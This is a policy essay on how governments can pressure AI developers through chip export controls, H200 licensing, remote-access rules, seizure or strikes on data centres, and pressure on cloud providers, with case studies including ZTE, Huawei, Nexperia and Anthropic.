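The United States has real control over chips, but China can retaliate if that control is used against it, because it dominates the supply of rare earths and several minor metals that electronics and weapons makers need. After China tightened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, the two countries agreed to a truce, and Washington suspended for a year its rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. In November 2026, days after new American chip controls, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On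 Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* notes that China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month.

### Whom the controls bind

An American developer needs no export licence to buy chips for a data centre in Texas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China, requires the seller to certify that these exports will not delay any American customer's order. Shipments to China also may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. When chips are scarce, rules like these give American developers priority. To deprive Anthropic of chips at home, the government would have to pressure the chipmakers or use the Defense Production Act to put other buyers first.

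Chinese developers face the controls everywhere, because the rules depend on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is as restricted in Malaysia as ByteDance is in Beijing. A European developer such as Mistral can buy the chips it wants for now, but that depends on American policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also lets the commerce secretary add countries after consulting one other senior official. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the sellers file reports, so American developers can build data centres in Brazil more easily than Brazilian developers can.

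### Stock and flow

Export controls on chips block new deliveries but don't disable chips already installed. A developer cut off today can therefore keep serving its existing model, and the harm comes later, when its rivals buy chips that it can't.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019. If two developers started with equal fleets and only one kept growing at that rate, the other would have about 40% of its computing performance after a year.

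| Time since the last delivery | Frozen fleet as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|
| 39 days | 91% |
| 3 months | 80% |
| 1 year | 40% |
| 2 years | 16% |

When Brazil suspended X, the platform lost most of its Brazilian users at once and gave in after three weeks. A chip cut-off lasting 39 days, as long as X's suspension, would leave a developer only 9 per cent behind, so withholding chips is a poor way for a government to force a concession within a month. Over two years the gap would be severe, but in that time the developer could find other chips, and the government could change its mind or lose an election.

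These figures probably understate the harm to the next model. In an invented example, two developers each have 100 units of computing power and use 60 to answer customers' questions and 40 to train. Over a year, demand from each developer's customers rises by half, so answering them takes 90 units. The frozen developer still has 100 units, which leaves 10 for training, while its rival now has 250, which leaves 160. The frozen developer has 40 per cent of its rival's computing power but only about 6 per cent of its training capacity. It could turn customers away to protect its research, but it would then lose revenue.

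However, 2.5 is a growth rate for the largest single systems, and few companies' whole fleets grow so steadily. A developer with a frozen chip supply can also train better models each year on the same chips if it keeps up with the field's methods, though it still falls behind its rivals. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips in about two months, a small fleet by the standards of American developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still said that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate in Washington's favour, so his remark is decent evidence that a developer needs more chips even when it uses them unusually well.

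### ZTE and Huawei

The United States has cut companies off from chips before. In April 2018 it banned American firms from supplying the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American components and stopped its main operations within about three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board.

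Huawei, a much larger Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, did not give in. The department put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei kept buying chips it had designed from TSMC until the department extended its rules on foreign-made goods in 2020, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, and its revenue fell by almost 30 per cent in 2021. In 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. By 2024 its revenue was nearly back to its 2020 peak.

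Part of the difference is that ZTE faced a list of demands it could meet. Huawei's critics in Washington thought any large Chinese equipment maker was a danger, and Huawei could not stop being one. A threat gives leverage only if the target can do something to end it. A target with no terms to meet has a strong reason to spend its money on substitutes, as Huawei did with its government's support.

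Each phone Huawei sold took a processor out of its stockpile, so its phone business shrank when the stockpile ran low. An AI developer's chips stay in the data centre and can run its models for years. Cutting off new chips should therefore hurt a developer more slowly than it hurt Huawei, and much more slowly than it hurt ZTE. But Huawei had a large home market and a state willing to pay for replacement chip factories. A developer in Canada or France would have neither, and would probably find a long American ban harder to survive.

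The department has used the Entity List against at least one developer of large models, China's Zhipu, which it added in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu disputed this. As with Huawei, there were no known terms for removal from the list. Zhipu kept releasing models and sold shares in Hong Kong a year later. No public case resembles a state withholding chips from a developer to settle a dispute over the developer's behaviour, then restoring them when the developer gives way.

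### The H20 ban and its reversal

In 2025 the controls gave governments more leverage over Nvidia than over any developer. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip for China. Its processing score was low enough to escape the existing limits, and its fast memory made it good at inference. In April the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

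Three months later the company announced the government had promised to grant licences. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for them, and Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from these chips in China. The arrangement was odd because the government was charging for permission it had first refused on national security grounds. It was also legally awkward, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

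The Chinese government then undermined the deal. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

Washington used its control over Nvidia's sales to get a share of the revenue, and China used its control over magnet exports to get Washington to relax its restrictions. Chinese developers had little say in any of this. They lost access to the chip for three months because of Washington, then largely lost it again because of Beijing. At the growth rate above, the first loss alone would have reduced their standing against a growing rival by about a fifth.

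### The H200 and two sets of licences

President Trump went further in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The bureau rates the H200 as more than six times as fast as the H20. The January rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to the limits that protect American buyers. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of every shipment, and buyers have to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the government also charged a 25 per cent tariff when the chips arrived in the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. Collecting the money on an import probably avoids the constitutional problem with the H20 deal.

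Supporters and opponents of these sales both talked about leverage. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. If Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, they will keep needing Nvidia, and Washington can threaten to stop the supply later. Opponents replied that a later ban cannot take back chips already in China. Both points are right, and which matters more depends on how many chips are sold. A few thousand a year would keep Chinese developers buying from Nvidia, while several hundred thousand would give them enough to train on for years, even if Washington then stopped the supply.

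Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all of which develop large models, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Few chips arrived, and in July Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible even though more buyers had licences. The American side was not causing all of the delay. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

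Beijing was delaying the chips by requiring its own import licences. In August it allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had an American allowance of up to about 100,000 chips and that most of it had to stay outside the mainland. This was hard to reconcile with the American rule, under which a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faces a presumption of denial. Hong Kong may have been one of the few places that satisfied both governments, since American export rules count it as part of China. By November about 600,000 H200s were stored there pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

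The clearest case so far of a state rationing chips to leading developers is China's rationing of chips to its own companies. They needed the computing power and had an American licence to buy it, but Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips. In the terms of the equal-split rule, Beijing was giving up some of the relationship's value to improve its own outside option, and its developers bore most of the loss. Nothing suggests that Beijing was punishing them, but ByteDance and Tencent now need their government's permission to buy chips that rivals in the United States can simply order.

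On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Its China sales of that generation of chips, which includes the H200, were $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Huang, the most vocal advocate of exports to China, had left a week earlier, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls. Beijing can reasonably cite the halt as proof that its developers should not depend on Nvidia. A critic in Beijing could answer that the developers would be better off now if their government had let the 600,000 chips in.

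### The United Arab Emirates

The Gulf states could offer concessions in return for chips. G42, an Emirati AI company, sold its investments in China and agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

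In July 2026 the United States went further, but only for the Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets Emirati government agencies and approved companies buy advanced chips without a licence. The Commerce Department cited the Emirates' help in the war against Iran, their controls on the resale of sensitive technology and their investments in the United States. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status, and that the Emirates had lobbied for it for years.

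The conditions leave Washington with a good deal of control. The approved companies are named in an annex that the department can amend, and everyone else in the Emirates still needs a licence. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 are listed only until 6 April 2027, by which time they must become American companies or apply to stay on the list. Brazil's supreme court would be unlikely to demand that X become a Brazilian company. The Emirates can accept such terms because the alternative is going back to waiting for licences one at a time.

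The list also covers American developers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) names eight approved American companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic is missing, and the rule includes no explanation. The omission came ten days after Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force. This timing may suggest a connection, but Anthropic may have had no plans to build in the UAE, and it can request approval like any other company. The list still shows how a government can use chip controls to put pressure on a developer in its own country. It does not affect sites in the United States, but it can determine which American developers can build in a country with plentiful energy and money.

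### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. In response, the November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the data centre will give companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power.

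That amount is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 750 H200s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, so 750 chips of similar speed would need about five months to repeat it. The limit would therefore allow a patient developer to train a model like the best Chinese one of 2024, but not one near the frontier of late 2026. It does not restrict small jobs, such as the distillation experiment that Muennighoff and colleagues ran on 16 chips. Sites count together only if their operators have linked them, so a Chinese developer could perhaps spread its inference over many small, unconnected data centres. It could not train a large model that way, because training needs very fast connections between the chips.

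The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. To recommend videos to TikTok users, ByteDance can rent as many foreign chips as it wants, subject to reporting, but it needs a licence to run a chatbot on the same machines.

The control also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner needs American permission, even though the chips arrived legally. Operators who were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States cannot easily switch off a machine in Johor, but it can refuse to send more chips, so it uses access to new chips to control how operators use the ones they have. This threat is weaker against an operator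 that doesn't want to expand.

Operators may contest the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. The bureau now says that its older rules already covered some of these arrangements. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the bureau has asked companies that read those rules more narrowly to report themselves. Even if a court would eventually reject the bureau's reading, a data centre owner with a pending order for new chips is unlikely to want a dispute with the bureau.

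The American government is divided on chip export policy. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which is unusual for an agency to announce about its own regulation. A few months earlier, the bureau's head had reportedly been hurrying H200 sales through. A foreign developer trying to predict American policy has to guess which officials will control it next year.

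The rule may cost the United States little, which makes it easier to keep. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress replied that it would not affect total revenue because of the backlog of orders for newer chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had an interest in reassuring investors, but so many other buyers are waiting that Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what Chinese customers would have bought. If the chip shortage ended, each ban would reduce Nvidia's sales, and its lobbying would be harder to ignore.

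### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Smugglers also add to China's supply. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that they had brought between ten thousand and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a smuggling case over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, in which the owner of a Texas company had pleaded guilty. Smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support, and a developer would struggle to build a very large, reliable system from them, so they are more useful for running models than for training the biggest ones.

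China's domestic chips matter more in the long run. Huawei's Ascend processors can run DeepSeek's models, and several Chinese cloud providers offered the models on Ascend within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. Training models on Ascend is harder. In August 2025 the press reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Huawei hardware, which is progress, though such models are usually much smaller than frontier language models.

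The other difficulty is how many chips Huawei can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside analysts thought it could deliver considerably more, partly because it had obtained a stockpile of parts made by TSMC. Even if Huawei could make 300,000 a year, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equaled about two years of its output, and each H200 is faster than Huawei's best chip of 2025. In November 2026, Beijing was asking its developers to do without roughly that many chips so that they would depend less on Washington later.

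## Data centres that a state can seize or cut off

Export controls reduce the number of chips a developer can get in the future. A government with a data centre on its territory can also send in the police to seize the chips already there, or cut off their power. Platforms mostly lacked this weakness. X left little behind when it closed its Brazilian office in 2024, but a developer cannot take a building full of chips with it. But the threat only has force if losing the data centre would hurt the developer, and if the government could use what it seized or trade it for something.

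### What the police would find

The chips are the most valuable things in an AI data centre, but a state that seized the centre would also get the building, the cooling plant and a grid connection, which can take years to obtain. The chips will run anyone's model, so competent technicians could use them to run an open-weight one. The manufacturer probably couldn't stop this remotely, since Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

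The state might also find a copy of the model weights. A careful developer encrypts the copy on the data centre's disks and keeps the key on a computer elsewhere. While the model runs, the weights are also in the chips' memory, which is erased when the power fails. A raid that began by cutting the electricity would therefore capture the hardware without a usable copy of the model. If the police left the power on, the developer could still erase the files from abroad.

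Nvidia's recent chips can also keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip. The developer's computer then releases the key only after receiving proof that the server is running approved software. This protection is weaker against someone who has physical possession of the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The attack let them forge such proofs. A government that wanted the weights would do better to tamper secretly with one server than to raid the building, because a raid warns the developer.

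Even a perfect raid would not bring the state the developer's engineers, its next model or its customers elsewhere.

### Where the data centres are

Few states have a frontier data centre to seize. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips, and the remaining 18 per cent to all other countries. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects little change by 2031, with about 15 per cent in China, 5 per cent in Europe and 11 per cent in the rest of the world outside the United States, leaving about 69 per cent for the United States.

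The largest sites are even more concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the electricity their computing hardware can draw, estimated from satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2026 the largest was the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 on average. Each site's figure could be off by a factor of 1.4 or more, but an error of that size would still leave the largest site in the United States. The five largest sites by planned size are also all American. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

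A country without large data centres may still use a lot of computing power. Pilz and colleagues note in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that people use many of these machines remotely. A German company's questions may be processed in Indiana, where German courts cannot seize the machines.

AI developers often don't own the data centres they use. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. It lists Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user, so a government that seized the site to punish Anthropic would be taking SpaceXAI's property.

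The United States has by far the most to seize but the least need to do so, since Lutnick got Fable 5 switched off with a letter. China can also give orders to its own developers without seizing or cutting off their data centres. Seizure would add most to the power of a state that hosts a large foreign data centre and has no other leverage over the developer. Only a few states come close to that position, and the United Arab Emirates is the clearest case.

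### How Russia put pressure on Google

Host states have put pressure on platforms mainly through the platforms' employees and money. In September 2021, Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after Russian officials reportedly threatened to prosecute particular employees. That December, a Moscow court fined Google 7.2 billion roubles, then about $98 million, for repeatedly failing to delete banned content.

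In the spring of 2022, bailiffs took the money from the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary. Google said the subsidiary could no longer pay staff or suppliers, and it filed for bankruptcy. Google had already moved many employees abroad, and Russians could still use Search and YouTube.

Russia also requires companies to store Russians' personal data on servers in the country. Google refused and paid small fines. If it had complied, the police would have had servers worth seizing. Google's main hardware in Russia was a set of servers inside local internet providers' networks, which held copies of popular videos so that they loaded faster. When YouTube slowed down in 2024, officials blamed Google for neglecting these servers, and Google denied that it was the cause. Either way, seizing them would have given Russia no leverage over Google, because they held only copies of videos.

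Russia got some money from Google and one concession, the removal of the app, while Google still had staff in Moscow. A developer's data centre also has staff, perhaps a few hundred technicians, and a government that wanted something quickly would probably threaten them before it considered seizing the chips.

### Emergency powers and their limits

Most governments can requisition property in a war or an emergency, usually with compensation. The best-known American attempt to take over an industry came in April 1952, during the Korean War, when President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf, because he had nobody else who could. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful because Congress had not authorised it.

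A US president who wanted to seize a data centre might try the Communications Act, which lets him take control of facilities for "wire communication" during a war or the threat of one. No court has decided whether that covers an AI data centre. The Defense Production Act would be the more obvious choice, but it is better suited to ordering a company's services than to taking its buildings. Many other governments have broader emergency powers and judges more willing to defer to them.

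### Nexperia

The nearest recent precedent for a state taking control of a technology company is the Dutch intervention in Nexperia, a Nijmegen-based company that makes simple chips carmakers use in huge numbers and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. In late September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked a Cold War-era law to control Nexperia because he feared that knowledge and production would leave Europe. The order let him block the company's decisions, while Wingtech remained the owner. In October a specialist chamber of the Amsterdam appeal court went further, suspending the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placing the shares with an administrator, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026).

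China responded within weeks by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant there, and Honda had to halt production of some cars. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Beijing lifted the ban after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, and that in November the Dutch government gave up its control of the company as a "show of goodwill", after less than two months.

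Although he had retreated, the court ordered an investigation in February 2026 and kept Zhang suspended. By then the Chinese and European halves of the company were barely cooperating, and each blamed the other for the interrupted supply of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. A Chinese court then froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) in assets of Nexperia and a Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). In November the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, whose shares had lost more than 70 per cent of their value that year (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials running Nexperia are now asking who might buy a stake.

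The Dutch kept Nexperia's headquarters but lost the use of its Chinese plant, which finished most of its chips. A European government that took over an American developer's local subsidiary would be in an even weaker position. It would control some leases and sales contracts, and the developer could withdraw the model the same day. The United States could also retaliate, and it could withhold more than the car chips that China held back.

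However, Wingtech is the one that has been losing money for over a year. If a developer's subsidiary held a valuable asset that couldn't be moved out of the country, such as a gigawatt of chips, a court could tie it up for just as long.

### Power and permits

Governments can also stop a data centre from opening without seizing anything. In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for connections to its power grid. A pause like this affects only sites still waiting for approval, so, like a chip ban, it limits what a developer can do next year. It is also much easier to defend in court than a seizure, because a government can cite a shortage of electricity and needn't accuse anyone.

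A general pause on new data centres is a poor way to discipline one company, since its rivals have to wait too. A pause aimed at that company alone would give the government more leverage but would lead to a lawsuit. Texas also has some power over sites that are already running. A 2025 state law lets the grid operator cut off large new users, but only during a power emergency, so the state couldn't use it in a dispute over a chatbot.

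Developers can reduce this risk by generating their own electricity, but then they need permission to burn the gas. Musk's company ran turbines at its first Memphis site for about a year before the county health department gave it a permit in July 2025. Officials will give that much latitude to a company they want to keep, but hostile officials could have shut the turbines down in the first month.

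### The drone strikes of March 2026

A hostile state may be able to destroy a data centre that it cannot seize. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati cloud region went offline. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware).

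Six months after the Iranian strikes, more than 130 services at Amazon's Abu Dhabi site and 140 at its Bahrain site were still disrupted, and the company had restored only five at each, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Water used to fight the fires had added to the damage. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost their data permanently. The United Arab Emirates normally requires local companies to keep their data in the country, but it let some of them move it abroad.

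These were ordinary cloud sites. An AI data centre is a better target because it is larger and costs far more, at least $50 billion per gigawatt by the Journal's estimate. The Emirates are considering spreading their planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, according to six people cited in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

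Iran has since tried to use the threat of further strikes as leverage. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, told governments and funds in the region to give no money, land or energy to AI firms that helped its enemies, or "face our enforcement", as quoted in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). So far this hasn't stopped construction, although insurance costs have risen sharply and some data centre developers' boards have become more cautious.

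### If Abu Dhabi took over an American site

The case most favourable to seizure is Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. G42's data centre division promised the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI had not signed a lease by September, according to the Journal, so both the lease and a seizure are hypothetical here.

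If OpenAI does move in and then refuses a demand from the Emirati government, perhaps for certain users' conversations, the government might be able to take over the site simply by locking the company out, because it already has power over the landlord. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 130 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would power roughly 110,000 chips, about three times as many as Washington let G42 buy in November 2025.

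| | First week | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | Shuts OpenAI out, holds or expels foreign staff, takes the chips | Runs open-weight models on the chips or rents them out |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Withdraw the keys, erase the weights, send users' questions to other sites, close Emirati accounts | Find 200 megawatts elsewhere and claim compensation |
| US government | Stops chip shipments, removes G42 from the list of licence-free buyers, freezes Emirati assets | Keeps the ban and presses other countries not to rent the chips |

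If Abu Dhabi seized the site, OpenAI's users would probably notice some slow answers in the first week. The site would be about a quarter of the size of Abilene, so losing it would hurt OpenAI, but the company would still have its best model and nearly all its customers. Abu Dhabi would have computing hardware worth about $10 billion by the Journal's estimate, but it would not have users' conversations unless OpenAI had stored them there unencrypted.

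The chips would lose value over the year. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a site with a fifth of the record holder's capacity would have about 6 per cent of the new record a year later. Parts also break. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, its engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about half of them caused by the chips or their memory. Emirati technicians could take parts from some servers to repair others, and failures are less disruptive when running a finished model than when training one, so the site might remain useful for several years.

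The Emirates' other interests make the seizure look foolish. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns part of OpenAI. On 2 November its state oil company, ADNOC, announced that it would use OpenAI's software to plan production (UA.News, *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and OpenAI could close that account within the hour. The government spent years persuading Washington to sell it chips, and seizing 110,000 chips would mean giving up the next million. It also relied on American-made air defences while Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at it.

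Abu Dhabi's incentive not to seize the chips depends on the United States still having something to withhold. G42's place on the list of licence-free buyers expires in April 2027. If the United States let it lapse, stopped the shipments and wound down its military protection, Abu Dhabi would have much less to lose, and Chinese developers would pay well for time on the chips. A seizure is therefore most likely after the United States has carried out its threats.

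Short of seizing the campus or cutting it off, a Gulf government would probably apply mild pressure, which could include holding back part of the power, delaying engineers' visas or insisting that local customers get more of the capacity. According to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the campus at full size could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand, so officials would always have a defensible reason to ration its power. OpenAI would find it hard to respond to such gradual pressure by erasing its weights and leaving.

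Developers can prepare for both military attacks on a data centre and interference by its host state. After the March strikes, the consultant Jesse Marks recommended contracts that let a company move critical AI systems to an allied country within minutes of a disruption, according to Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026). Such a contract would be equally useful in either case, provided the developer has spare chips elsewhere. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are also exploring "digital embassies", data centres where the host agrees to apply a foreign customer's law. A host that wanted the chips badly enough would ignore the agreement, but it would then have trouble attracting another customer.

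## Pressure through cloud providers, chipmakers and app stores

A government could deprive Anthropic of the chips at Colossus 1 without seizing them, by telling their owner, SpaceXAI, to stop renting them out. A company that a developer depends on to run or distribute its model is called an intermediary. Governments often pressure intermediaries because these companies usually care less about a dispute than the company at its centre does.

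Whether a threat works depends on what the intermediary expects to lose by obeying and by refusing. In an invented example, a cloud provider earns 30 a year from the government and 10 from a developer, and the government threatens to cancel all its contracts unless the provider drops the developer. If the provider is sure the government will follow through, it drops the developer. If it thinks there is only a one in four chance that the government would cancel and the courts would allow it, refusing costs 7.5 on average and obeying costs 10, so it refuses. The developer's own determination doesn't affect this calculation, so Anthropic could have lost its servers because Amazon gave in, even if Anthropic was ready to hold out for years.

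AI developers look more exposed to this than platforms were, because they rent scarce and expensive machines from a handful of companies.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. An amended version lists commitments to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). Anthropic owes the money even if it doesn't use the computing capacity, but pays only as the providers deliver the capacity. Its purchase and lease obligations, most of which are for computing, total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

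Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and can invest another $20 billion, according to Mint's *Explained*. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 per cent and carries no votes. Google is also an investor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic. Mint reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through these three companies.

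Amazon therefore cannot outvote Anthropic's management, but it can affect the company in other ways. In June, a jailbreak report from Amazon's researchers gave officials their reason for suspending Fable 5.

| Developer | Main sources of computing power | Suppliers that have invested in it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and smaller clouds | Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia |
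| Google | Its own data centres and chips | None |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, with Nvidia's chips | None |
| SpaceXAI | Its own data centres, with Nvidia's chips | Nvidia |

OpenAI once depended almost entirely on Microsoft. In October 2025 it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's other orders. OpenAI has since also bought capacity from Amazon.

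Anthropic has also spread its orders among chip designers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) lists chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. This protects Anthropic in a dispute with any one of them, but TSMC makes all four companies' chips in Taiwan.

### The ban on commercial activity

When Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation on 27 February 2026, he also declared a much broader ban. With immediate effect, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He did not define commercial activity. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from buying a Claude subscription.

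The sentence would also have covered nearly all of Anthropic's important suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell cloud services to the military, so they would have had to stop renting servers to Anthropic and reselling Claude. If owning shares counts as commercial activity, Amazon and Google would have had to sell their stakes. The same would have applied to Nvidia's chips and its investment. Today the sentence would cover SpaceX too, which launches military satellites. SpaceX's prospectus records a cloud agreement with Anthropic worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If all of these companies had obeyed, Claude would have gone offline worldwide.

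None of the three cloud providers dropped Anthropic. In the days after the formal designation, each said that Claude would stay available to customers for work unconnected with the Department of War. The companies did not say they would defy the secretary, but they treated only the formal designation, which was narrower than the sentence in his post, as legally binding. Microsoft then filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the measures.

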